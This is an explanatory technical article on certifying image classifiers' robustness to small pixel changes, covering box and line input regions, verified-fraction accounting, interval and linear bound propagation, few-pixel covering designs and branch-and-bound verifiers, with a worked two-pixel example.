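# Certifying that image classifiers are robust to small input changes: box-shaped and line-shaped input regions

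## Local robustness, input regions and the verified fraction

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a trained classifier return a different label. They call images altered this way adversarial examples. Testing can find them, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. In neural network verification, a tool called a verifier takes a classifier, an image and a precisely defined set of altered versions of that image, and tries to prove that the classifier gives every version the same label as the original.

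Nobody can prove that an image classifier is right, because nobody can write down mathematically what it takes for a picture to show a cat. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives this as the reason the field works on narrower properties that people can write down, and robustness to small changes is the most studied of them. The set of altered images is usually either a box, in which each pixel varies independently within its own interval, or a line, along which all the pixels change together, as when someone brightens a photograph.

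### Pixels, scores and the margin

A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard data set, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a vector of 784 numbers. Verification research concentrates on ReLU networks, which pass this vector through two kinds of layers. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A ReLU layer replaces each number z with max(0, z), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into pieces and the output follows a single affine formula within each piece.

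The last layer produces a score for each class, often called a logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier gives the correct label when the margin is positive and a wrong one when it is negative. So for a correctly classified image, proving that the label stays the same across a set of altered versions means proving that the smallest margin in the set is above zero.

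A network with only two pixels can serve as a running example. Suppose it sorts two-pixel patches into "flat" and "edge", and has two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

The score for "flat" is always 0.3, and the score for "edge" is h1 + h2. The image (0.5, 0.5) has two equally grey pixels and its correct label is "flat", so the margin is 0.3 − h1 − h2. At most one of the two hidden units can be above zero at a time, so their sum is the difference in brightness between the pixels, |x1 − x2|. The margin is therefore 0.3 − |x1 − x2|, which equals 0.3 at this image.

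### Boxes and lines

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, state the property in its general form. A classifier is locally robust at an image x, with respect to a set C(x) of allowed perturbations, if

x′ ∈ C(x) ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

for every x′. The set C(x) is the input region. Nothing in the definition fixes its shape, and a claim of local robustness means little until someone says which region it refers to.

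A box of radius ε around an image x contains every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i. It is also called an L-infinity ball, because the L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. An everyday example of such a change is pixel noise, which makes some pixels slightly too bright and others slightly too dark, with no pattern.

A line needs two endpoint images, Q and R. The region is then the set of points

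Q + α(R − Q), with α running from 0 to 1.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, analysed regions of this form. Uniform brightening fits this form exactly, with Q as the original image, R as the same image with one constant added to every pixel, and α as the measure of how far the brightening has gone. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used both shapes on one Airbus network, with a box for noise and a line for brightness.

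In the two-pixel network, we can work out the true answers by hand. Over a box of radius ε, the worst case raises one pixel by ε and lowers the other by ε. This makes the difference between them 2ε and the smallest margin 0.3 − 2ε. The label can't change for any ε below 0.15, and at exactly 0.15 the two scores tie in the worst case. Uniform brightening adds the same amount to both pixels, so their difference stays at zero and the margin stays at 0.3, however large that amount is.

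Brightening an image by up to ε traces half of a diagonal of the box of radius ε, so a proof for the box also covers the brightening line. A proof for the line does not cover the box. At ε = 0.2 the box contains the image (0.7, 0.3), where the margin is −0.1 and the label flips to "edge", while every image on the line is still safe. The images that flip fill two small triangles in opposite corners, which together make up 6.25 percent of the square. Local robustness requires every image in the region to keep its label, so a single bad corner is enough to violate it. With 784 pixels, the box has 784 independent directions in which to look for such a corner, while the line still has only one.

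A robustness proof for one input region gives no information about realistic changes outside it, and a box of radius ε can exclude changes that look minor to a person. Albarghouthi gives the example of a handwritten 7 with one small bright dot added in a black area. Any reader still sees a 7, but the pixels under the dot have gone from 0 to 1, so the L-infinity distance between the two images is 1. A box of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images. No classifier could sensibly label all of these 7, so a box small enough to be provable excludes the image with the dot. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, make a similar point about rotations and shifts of the image, which regions defined by pixel distance are unlikely to cover.

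### What a verifier can answer

A query to a verifier consists of a network, an image, a region and, in practice, a time limit. The verifier may prove local robustness, return a counterexample (an image inside the region that gets a different label), or stop without an answer because it ran out of time or memory or its method was too coarse to decide. Many papers report these outcomes in the vocabulary of logic solvers, which can confuse newcomers. The solver searches for a counterexample, so "UNSAT" means that none exists and the network is locally robust, while "SAT" means that the solver found one.

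A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust region robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. For the two-pixel network, a complete verifier would return a proof at ε = 0.1, where the smallest margin is 0.1, and a counterexample such as (0.7, 0.3) at ε = 0.2. A sound but incomplete verifier might return neither at ε = 0.1. Such verifiers save time by working with a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value a layer can take but may also include score combinations that no real image produces. If the label fails somewhere in the relaxation, it may be at one of those combinations, so failure to prove robustness is not evidence of a counterexample.

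Complete verifiers mostly work by branch and bound, splitting a hard query into easier cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma and colleagues point out that modern verifiers have to enforce timeouts on large models, which makes them incomplete in practice even if they are complete in theory. Accordingly, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines each "instance" in the field's annual contest as a network, a property and a timeout.

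Of the two definite answers, a violation is easier to check than robustness. The competition organisers generally do not know in advance whether a given region is robust. When two tools disagree, the organisers place the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation, and they can check its proposed counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof of robustness covers infinitely many images, and there is no comparably quick way to check it.

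Sampling is not enough either, even on a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared an exact analysis with a finite sample of points for a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Along one line of approaching positions, the sample showed the network steadily advising a weak left turn. The exact analysis found a stretch in the middle, between sample points, where the network advised a strong left turn.

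Soundness proofs usually concern an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step, and its result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of their environment and change behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. Because they were designed to do so, the result does not show how often rounding would invalidate a certificate for an ordinary classifier. It does mean that "sound" in the literature normally describes the mathematical network, and that a separate argument is needed to show that a certificate holds for the running program.

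Most papers use "verify" and "certify" almost interchangeably. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a verifier, which takes a fixed ε and tries to prove robustness, from a certifiable model, which comes with a procedure that returns a safe radius for each image. A complete verifier could find such a radius by bisection, raising ε when the label is safe and lowering it when it is not. This works because a label that is safe in a large box is also safe in any smaller box around the same image. For (0.5, 0.5), the search would converge to 0.15.

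### Counting over many images

Researchers run the same query on hundreds or thousands of test images and report the verified fraction, which is the share of those images whose whole region the verifier proved robust. This fraction depends on both the network and the verifier, although people often read it as a measurement of the network alone.

Suppose we test N images, all correctly classified, with the same region for each. Let V be the images that a sound verifier proves robust, T the images that really are robust, and A the images for which an attack (a search program that hunts for counterexamples) succeeds. Soundness puts every member of V in T. No member of T can be in A, since a robust image has no counterexample to find. Dividing the three counts by N gives

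|V|/N ≤ |T|/N ≤ 1 − |A|/N

or, in words, verified fraction ≤ true robust fraction ≤ fraction surviving the attack. The middle quantity is the one everybody wants, and for networks of any size it is usually out of reach. A better verifier raises the lower end and a better attack brings down the upper end. Images between the two have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes this bracket and gives an MNIST example where it stays wide. The slower of two verifiers certified 22 percent of the images on its own. Running the faster one first and sending only the leftover images to the slower one raised the figure to 36 percent, partly because the slower one often failed to converge on images that the faster one could handle. The network was the same throughout, so the rise came entirely from the change in verification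 method. The upper bound was 48 percent, so at least 12 percent of the images remained undecided even then.

The bracket holds only if all three fractions share a denominator, which published figures sometimes make hard to ensure. Elboher and colleagues ran their verifier on the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that their network classified correctly. For noise and brightness, they then reported percentages of the 1,097 images on which the analysis had not timed out. If the verifier had proved 500 images robust at some setting (an invented number), that would be 45.6 percent of 1,097, 43.7 percent of 1,145, or 37.3 percent of 1,342. If none of the 48 dropped images was robust and the remaining 597 analyzed images all had counterexamples, the true robust fraction of correctly classified images would be 43.7 percent, below the reported 45.6 percent. Leaving out timeouts can therefore turn the verified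 fraction from a lower bound into an overestimate, because it removes hard cases from the sample. Counting timeouts as unproved keeps it a lower bound.

Certified accuracy avoids one of these ambiguities by always dividing by the total number of test images. Brau and colleagues define it as the fraction of test samples that are both correctly classified and certified at the chosen radius. In the invented case above, it is the 37.3 percent figure. It equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the verified fraction among correctly classified images, so stable but incorrect predictions do not increase it.

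A certificate shows only that the label is stable within the stated region. If a classifier mistakes a van for an aircraft, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake throughout the box. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class, so every image gets a certificate at any radius. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the verified fraction over all images would be 100 percent, but the certified accuracy would be 10 percent. Restricting the test to correctly classified images would not reveal the problem, because the verified fraction would still be 100 percent.

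They also conclude that when a system is deployed and nobody has the correct label, an operator cannot tell from a certificate whether the input is clean. An image that an attacker has already altered can also lie in a stable region and be certified for the wrong class. I find the logic hard to dispute, but the problem matters less for test-set experiments, where the researchers know the labels and can discard misclassified images before they start.

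For a line-shaped region, a verifier can prove a lower bound on the proportion of the line's length that keeps the label. This bound is the line's verified fraction. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) computes guaranteed bounds of this kind. In its worked example, the analysis cuts the path into pieces and weights each piece by the share of the original segment it represents. Pieces with a combined weight of 0.6 lie wholly on the correct side of the decision boundary, and the remaining piece crosses it, so the verified fraction is 0.6. A point chosen uniformly at random on the segment therefore keeps the label with probability at least 0.6.

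In the two-pixel network, let Q be (0.5, 0.5) and R be (0.9, 0.5), so that only the first pixel brightens. The margin along the line is 0.3 − 0.4α, which stays positive until α reaches 0.75. The verified share can therefore be as high as 75 percent, but the line is not robust and does not count toward the verified fraction. If ten test images each have a line with a verified share of 90 percent and a counterexample in the rest, the mean verified share is 90 percent and the verified fraction is zero.

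## Certifying a box by bounding every layer

To prove that a classifier is robust over a box, a verifier must find a positive lower bound on the margin throughout the box. The method that needs the least computation starts from the range of each pixel and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. These ranges are a relaxation, so they include every value a unit can take but may be wider than necessary.

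An attack only bounds the smallest margin from above, because its search may miss the worst image in the box. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the example of an image of an eight and a box of radius 0.1 around it. An attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts found only images that the network still labelled "eight", but an exhaustive search of the same box found one that the network labelled "two".

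### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation keeps one interval for each unit. Suppose an affine layer computes Wz + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants. Write μ for the centres of the incoming intervals and r for their radii, meaning half their widths. The outgoing intervals then have

centre = Wμ + b

radius = |W| r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer as an ordinary image would. The radii add up with absolute weights because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest.

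ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the bounds on its output. An interval from l to u becomes one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

After bounding the last layer, the verifier subtracts the upper bound on each other class's score from the lower bound on the correct class's score. If every difference is positive, it has proved the box robust. Gowal and colleagues tighten this step by bounding the margin, the difference between two scores, directly. Both scores are affine functions of the last hidden layer, so the verifier can subtract one class's weights from the other's before computing the bound. A hidden unit that adds the same amount to both scores then cancels out, whereas its uncertainty would count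 twice if the verifier bounded the scores separately.

In the two-pixel network from the previous section, the hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and the margin is 0.3 − h1 − h2. Over a box of radius ε around (0.5, 0.5), the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each pixel has centre 0.5 and radius ε.
2. Each difference, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, has centre 0 and radius 2ε, so it lies between −2ε and 2ε.
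3. After ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2ε.
4. The "edge" score lies between 0 and 4ε, so the margin is at least 0.3 − 4ε.

At ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.1, which certifies the box. At ε = 0.1 the bound is −0.1 and certification fails, although the true smallest margin is 0.3 − 2ε = 0.1. Intervals certify this image only for radii below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

The error comes in at step 4. h1 reaches 2ε only when the first pixel is brighter than the second by 2ε, and h2 reaches 2ε only when the first pixel is darker than the second by 2ε. No image can meet both conditions, but the intervals give only each unit's separate range, so the bound includes the impossible case where both units are large at once.

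Each further layer can add an error of this kind, because the method puts a new box around the shape the previous layer produced. Interval bounds are therefore often useless on a network that wasn't trained with them, though training with them can make them much tighter.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can remedy this by storing a formula for each unit as well as a range. If one unit depends on x1 − x2 and another on x2 − x1, the formulas let these terms cancel when a later layer adds the units. Affine layers preserve such formulas exactly, so only ReLU is difficult to handle.

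*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, a method of this type. It starts from pre-activation bounds, which are a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value z that enters each ReLU. If l is at least zero, the unit is always active and its output is z. If u is at most zero, the unit is always inactive and its output is zero. Both cases are linear, so they need no approximation. A unit with l below zero and u above zero is unstable and needs a relaxation.

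For an unstable unit, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This is the line through the ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards at zero, so it never rises above that line. Fast-Lin uses the parallel line through the origin, uz / (u − l), as the lower bound.

Once every unstable unit has a pair of lines, the verifier works backwards from the margin, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. To get a lower bound, it replaces each unit with a positive weight by its lower line and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is an affine function of the values entering those units, which are affine functions of the layer before. The verifier substitutes these functions and repeats the process until the bound depends only on the pixels.

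It then has a function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin inside the box, with one weight aᵢ per pixel. The minimum of this function over a box of radius ε around an image x₀ has a closed form:

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … )

Each pixel is set to whichever end of its interval lowers the sum. The same procedure can compute the pre-activation bounds l and u by treating each hidden unit in turn as if it were the output.

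In the two-pixel network both units are unstable, with l = −2ε and u = 2ε. The upper line has slope ½:

h1 ≤ ½(x1 − x2) + ε

h2 ≤ ½(x2 − x1) + ε

Both units have negative weights in the margin, so both upper lines go in. The pixel terms cancel and leave

margin ≥ 0.3 − 2ε

This is the exact minimum. At ε = 0.1 it equals 0.1, so linear bounds certify the box that interval bounds could not certify. The linear bounds are exact here only at the worst corners. At the centre of the box, the true margin is 0.3 but the linear function is still 0.3 − 2ε. This gap does not affect certification, which depends only on the minimum.

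The minimum is usually not exact on larger networks either. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with Reluplex, an early complete solver, on networks small enough for Reluplex to find the smallest change that flips a label. That change was two to three times the radius Fast-Lin could certify, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, they compared Fast-Lin with linear programming, a slower and generally tighter way to use the same kind of relaxation. The certified radii were within 35 percent of each other, and usually within about 10 percent.

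Any fast method may have to give somewhat loose bounds. Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest input change that alters the label given by a network with n neurons to within a factor of 0.99 ln n. They measured an input change by the sum of its pixel changes, so the theorem does not apply directly to boxes.

### Choosing the lower line

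The lower line need not be parallel to the upper one. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which allows the two slopes to differ and picks the lower line's slope separately for each unit.

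A good choice of α depends on whether more of the unit's input range lies above or below zero. The area between the lower line and the ReLU graph is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is smallest at α = 1 when u is larger than |l|, and at α = 0 when u is smaller. By choosing α adaptively, CROWN certified radii up to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin's. It also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, and took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

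An area-based rule sets each unit's slope separately, but the final bound depends on how the units combine. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore improve the slopes by gradient steps, a method now usually called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound is sound even if the search stops far from the best slopes.

The lower bound on the two-pixel margin never used a lower line, so α-CROWN has nothing to improve there. The slopes do matter for the lowest possible "edge" score, h1 + h2. Replacing the units with α1(x1 − x2) and α2(x2 − x1) gives

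h1 + h2 ≥ (α1 − α2)(x1 − x2)

whose minimum over the box is −2ε|α1 − α2|. With slopes of 1 and 0 and ε = 0.1, the bound is −0.2, an impossible value for a sum of two ReLUs. Gradient steps would bring the slopes together and raise the bound to 0, which is exact. In a deeper network the next layer would then start from a narrower range.

This effect on later layers gives α-CROWN an advantage over linear programming. A linear program can use both lower limits on a ReLU at once (at least 0 and at least z), and for fixed values of l and u, the best possible slopes only match its answer. But Xu and colleagues also adjust the slopes used to compute l and u, which can shrink the relaxation and give a tighter result than a linear program that takes l and u as given. The calculations also run in parallel on graphics processors, which made them practical for branch and bound, where a verifier repeats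 the bounding step for thousands of cases.

### A brightness line inside a box

A verifier that accepts only boxes can still try to certify a line by using the smallest box that contains it. Suppose the two pixels of (0.5, 0.5) brighten or darken together by up to 0.1. The images then form a line from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6), and the margin is 0.3 at every point on it. The bounding box lets each pixel vary independently between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is the same box of radius 0.1 as before. Interval propagation again returns −0.1 and fails to certify the line.

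Linear bounds certify this box, and therefore the line inside it, but they also fail on a longer line. If the brightness changes by up to 0.2, the bounding box contains the counterexample (0.7, 0.3), so no sound verifier can certify the box, however tight its bounds are. The problem arises before the first layer, because replacing the line with a box loses the fact that the pixels change together. Writing both pixels as 0.5 + t would preserve this fact, since x1 − x2 is then zero for every t. Exact methods for lines start from a one-parameter description like this.

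### Boxes with unequal sides

An attacker may instead completely change just a few pixels. Albarghouthi's handwritten 7 with a bright dot lies outside any equal-sided box small enough to certify. A box with unequal sides can include it if each pixel under the dot can range from 0 to 1 and every other pixel is fixed.

The methods above need almost no change to handle a different radius for each pixel. Interval propagation starts from those radii, and the closed-form minimum uses each pixel's own two limits. But nobody knows in advance which pixels an attacker will pick, so a verifier has to cover every set of t pixels to prove that no change to any t pixels can flip the label. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six.

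Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, avoid checking every set of t pixels separately. If a network is robust when 30 particular pixels are free to change, it is also robust to changes in any four of them, so verifying a single box can settle many sets at once. The verifier needs a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design.

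A small one shows how this saves work. Take seven pixels, A to G, and suppose that an attacker can change two of them. There are 21 pairs, but these seven blocks of three contain them all:

ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, AEF, BFG, ACG

This design replaces 21 proofs with seven, but designs this good exist only for particular numbers of points, and 784 is not usually one of them. The verifier CoVerD starts from a design on more points, picks 784 of them at random to represent the pixels, and deletes the rest from every block. Any t of the remaining points still share a block, although the blocks now differ in size.

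CoVerD sends each block to GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor. When GPUPoly fails to verify a block, CoVerD covers the block with smaller ones and runs GPUPoly on those. If GPUPoly fails on a block of t pixels, CoVerD uses an exact solver. The combination is sound and complete, given enough time.

Larger blocks mean fewer boxes, but each box is harder to prove. Shapira and colleagues report one run for a fully connected MNIST network and four changed pixels. In a sample of random blocks, GPUPoly proved 94.05 percent of those with 34 free pixels and only 65.85 percent of those with 41. CoVerD chose a design of 292,561 blocks averaging about 34 pixels over one of 137,561 blocks averaging about 41, because it predicted that the extra failures would take more time than the smaller design would save.

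Certifying this single image took 23.49 minutes on eight graphics processors and 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, and the exact solver was never needed. Checking a separate box for every set of four pixels would have required roughly 24,000 times as many boxes.

The computation grows quickly with t. For one small convolutional MNIST network, verifying a robust image took an average of about 9,900 completed GPUPoly calls at three pixels and about 5.9 million at six. CoVerD verified robust images 5.1 times faster on average than its predecessor, Calzone, at five pixels. On a harder set of tests with five or six changed pixels and a five-hour limit, it finished 73 percent of the cases, and it proved some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes. The 73 percent includes images for which CoVerD found a counterexample, so the fraction it proved robust is lower. The tests started with only ten images per network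 and excluded any that the network misclassified.

#### A tighter bound for few-pixel changes

A box with 34 free pixels lets all of them change together, which is far more than the property requires, since the attacker may change only four. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) includes the limit of t changes in the bound itself.

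The new bound, called top-t, changes the last step of linear bound propagation. For each free pixel, the verifier calculates how far that pixel alone could lower the linear function. The ordinary box bound subtracts all of these amounts, while top-t subtracts only the t largest. For a linear function, this gives the exact minimum over all changes to at most t pixels, so any remaining error comes from the lines used to bound the ReLUs.

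Their worked example has three inputs, each between −1 and 1, with starting values −0.3, 0 and 0.65. One hidden unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which equals 3.95 at the start. The first input can lower this value by up to 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. The third has the largest effect partly because it starts near the top of its range, so it can fall by 1.65 but rise by only 0.35. The box bound subtracts all three amounts and gets −12. If only two inputs may change, top-t subtracts the two largest amounts and gets −10.6. Applied throughout the small network, the box method gives a lower bound of −1 on the output and top-t gives 0.05, so only top-t proves that the output is non-negative.

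They also tested a different enclosure, a stretched diamond around the image, whose volume in high dimensions is almost the same as that of the smallest convex set containing all the allowed changes. Its bound subtracts t times the single largest amount, because at the diamond's corners one pixel uses the whole allowance and leaves its permitted range. In the example this gives 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, which is worse than the plain box. The plain box also did better in their experiments when more than four pixels changed, despite its far greater volume. A linear bound depends on how far a region extends in the worst direction, and volume is a poor measure of that.

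Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested whether top-t could replace the covering altogether when one pixel changes. They left all pixels free and ran a single bounding pass on each correctly classified image among the first 100 in each test set. They took the true number of robust images from Calzone, which is complete. In the table, "PGD" marks networks trained on adversarial examples.

| Data set and network | Correctly classified | Robust to any one-pixel change | Proved by one top-t pass |
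|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, PGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

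For the large MNIST network, one method verifies none of the images and the other verifies 97 percent of those classified correctly. A reader who saw only the last column would rank this network far below the fully connected one, although the two are about equally robust to this attack.

The zeros come from freeing all the pixels at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested how the success rate depends on the number of free pixels by drawing 500 random blocks of each size up to 200 pixels, for one image on each of three MNIST networks. Top-t never had a lower success rate than the box bound, and its advantage was greatest for large blocks and for small t. With top-t bounds, CoVerD can therefore use fewer, larger blocks. On its hardest tests, this made verifying robust images 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, depending on the network. The combined tool was sometimes slightly slower on non-robust images,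 but only in cases that both versions finished within minutes.

### Checking a certificate by machine

All these proofs depend on a program computing the bounds correctly. A second program can check a single bounding pass. A certificate for the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1 could list the pre-activation bounds −0.2 and 0.2, the two upper lines, and the final margin bound of 0.1. The checker would confirm that the pre-activation bounds follow from the box, that the lines lie above ReLU between those bounds, and that substituting the lines gives 0.1. The check doesn't depend on how the lines were found, so slopes from a long α-CROWN search are as easy to check as slopes from a simple rule.

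*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of checking into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small trusted core checks every proof. TorchLean represents a network as a graph of basic operations, each with a precise mathematical meaning. It uses the same graph to run the network, propagate interval and CROWN-style bounds, and check certificates. An outside verifier can supply a certificate, but TorchLean accepts it only after checking it against the graph.

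The shared graph addresses a weakness in the usual workflow, where engineers train a network in one framework, export it to another format and verify the exported copy. If the export changes, say, how the network pads the edges of an image, the certificate may be correct for the copy but not apply to the network in use.

Lean's guarantee covers the mathematical meaning of the graph and the claims checked against it, for the operations that TorchLean supports. It does not cover the fast graphics-processor routines that may run the network, which George and colleagues treat as explicit outside interfaces and do not claim to have verified. TorchLean can interpret a graph with exact real numbers or with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a margin bound proved for real numbers does not automatically hold for floating-point numbers. The rounding problem that Szász and colleagues exploited therefore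 remains unless the theorem is about the arithmetic that the deployed program uses.

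## Deciding boxes completely, and the 2025 verification competition

When a bounding pass returns a negative number, the box may contain a counterexample or the bound may be loose. A complete verifier has to find out which. It can give an optimisation solver an exact description of the network, or split the problem into smaller cases until fast bounds are tight enough. Both approaches use the fact that a ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed one of these two behaviours for every unstable unit, the network is affine and the smallest margin is easy to compute.

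### An exact encoding of one ReLU

Mixed-integer programming optimises a linear function under linear constraints, while forcing some of the variables to be whole numbers. Suppose that a value z between l and u enters a ReLU, with l below zero and u above it, and call the output h. One extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, is enough to describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ ua

h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

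If a is 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z. Together with the second line this gives h = z, and the first line then rules out negative z. If a is 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and the second line rules out positive z. The terms with u and l only switch off whichever constraint doesn't apply.

Any valid l and u keep the encoding exact, so interval propagation can supply them. Tighter values still help, because the solver begins by letting a take fractional values. Eliminating a from the constraints then leaves

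h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

which is the upper line from the linear bounds of the previous section. The solver therefore starts from the familiar relaxation and removes the error by forcing each a to 0 or 1.

For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, there are two such variables and four ways to set them. If h1 is active and h2 is inactive, the margin is 0.3 − (x1 − x2), which is at least 0.1. By symmetry, the margin is also at least 0.1 if h2 is active and h1 is inactive. The other two settings are possible only when x1 = x2, where the margin is 0.3. The smallest margin is therefore 0.1, so the box is robust.

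The same encoding can also find the largest safe radius. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) finds, for each incorrect class, the smallest pixel change that makes its score equal the correct class's score. The smallest of these changes is the exact radius, which is 0.15 for the two-pixel network. The paper does this for networks with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of at most 100 units each.

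### Branch and bound on ReLU signs

For larger networks, the most successful tools split on ReLU signs themselves and use fast linear bounds on each case. The best known is α,β-CROWN, whose developers are led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In outline, it works like this:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box, and stop with a proof if it is positive.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and create two branches, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.
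3. Bound the margin in each branch and discard the branches where the bound is positive.
4. Split the remaining branches again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Interval propagation gave a margin bound of −0.1 for the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, because it allowed both hidden units to reach 0.2 at once. Splitting the box on the sign of x1 − x2 gives a tighter bound. In the branch where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the difference lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does h1. The input to h2 is x2 − x1, which lies between −0.2 and 0, so h2 is zero. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The other branch is symmetric and gives the same bound, so the network is robust on the whole box.

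This calculation used the split twice, once for each hidden unit. A plain interval method that split only on h1 would not detect that h2 had become inactive. It would keep h2's upper bound at 0.2, and its bound for the first branch would stay at −0.1. So the verifier needs a way to carry information from a split to the rest of the network.

### How a split enters the bound

The β in α,β-CROWN is a multiplier that does this. Suppose that linear bounding has produced a function g(x) that never exceeds the margin in a branch where some unit's input z(x) is at least zero. For any β ≥ 0 and any image in the branch,

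g(x) ≥ g(x) − βz(x)

since the subtracted term can't be negative there. The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the branch. Outside the branch z is negative, so subtracting βz raises the function and makes the excluded images less likely to set the minimum. In the other branch, where z is at most zero, the verifier adds βz instead.

Bounding the lowest possible "edge" score, h1 + h2, shows the effect of β. In the branch with x1 ≥ x2, h1 equals x1 − x2 and h2 is at least zero, so the score is at least x1 − x2. Minimising this over the whole box gives −0.2, at an image that the branch excludes. With β = 1 the function becomes (x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2), so the bound is 0, which is exact. With β = 0.5 and β = 2 the bounds are still valid but looser, at −0.1 and −0.2 respectively.

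In a deeper network, z depends on earlier ReLUs, so the verifier subtracts βz when the backward pass reaches that unit's layer and then keeps substituting lines for the earlier units. Each split has its own multiplier, and gradient steps improve the multipliers together with the slopes α. Stopping these steps early gives a looser bound, but one that is still sound. The box is the same in every branch, so its closed-form minimum still works and a graphics processor can bound many branches in parallel.

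In 2025 the developers added Clip-and-Verify, which uses split constraints to tighten the ranges of other units and to discard parts of the problem that cannot contain a counterexample. Switching off h2 in the two-pixel example is a tightening of this kind. The developers report that Clip-and-Verify cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half in one family of control problems.

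### Why the number of cases can explode

A network with n unstable units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about a billion for 30 units. Branch and bound usually visits only a small part of them, because a positive bound on one branch settles every case below it. But if the bounds stay negative until the verifier has fixed k units along every path, it has to process 2ᵏ branches.

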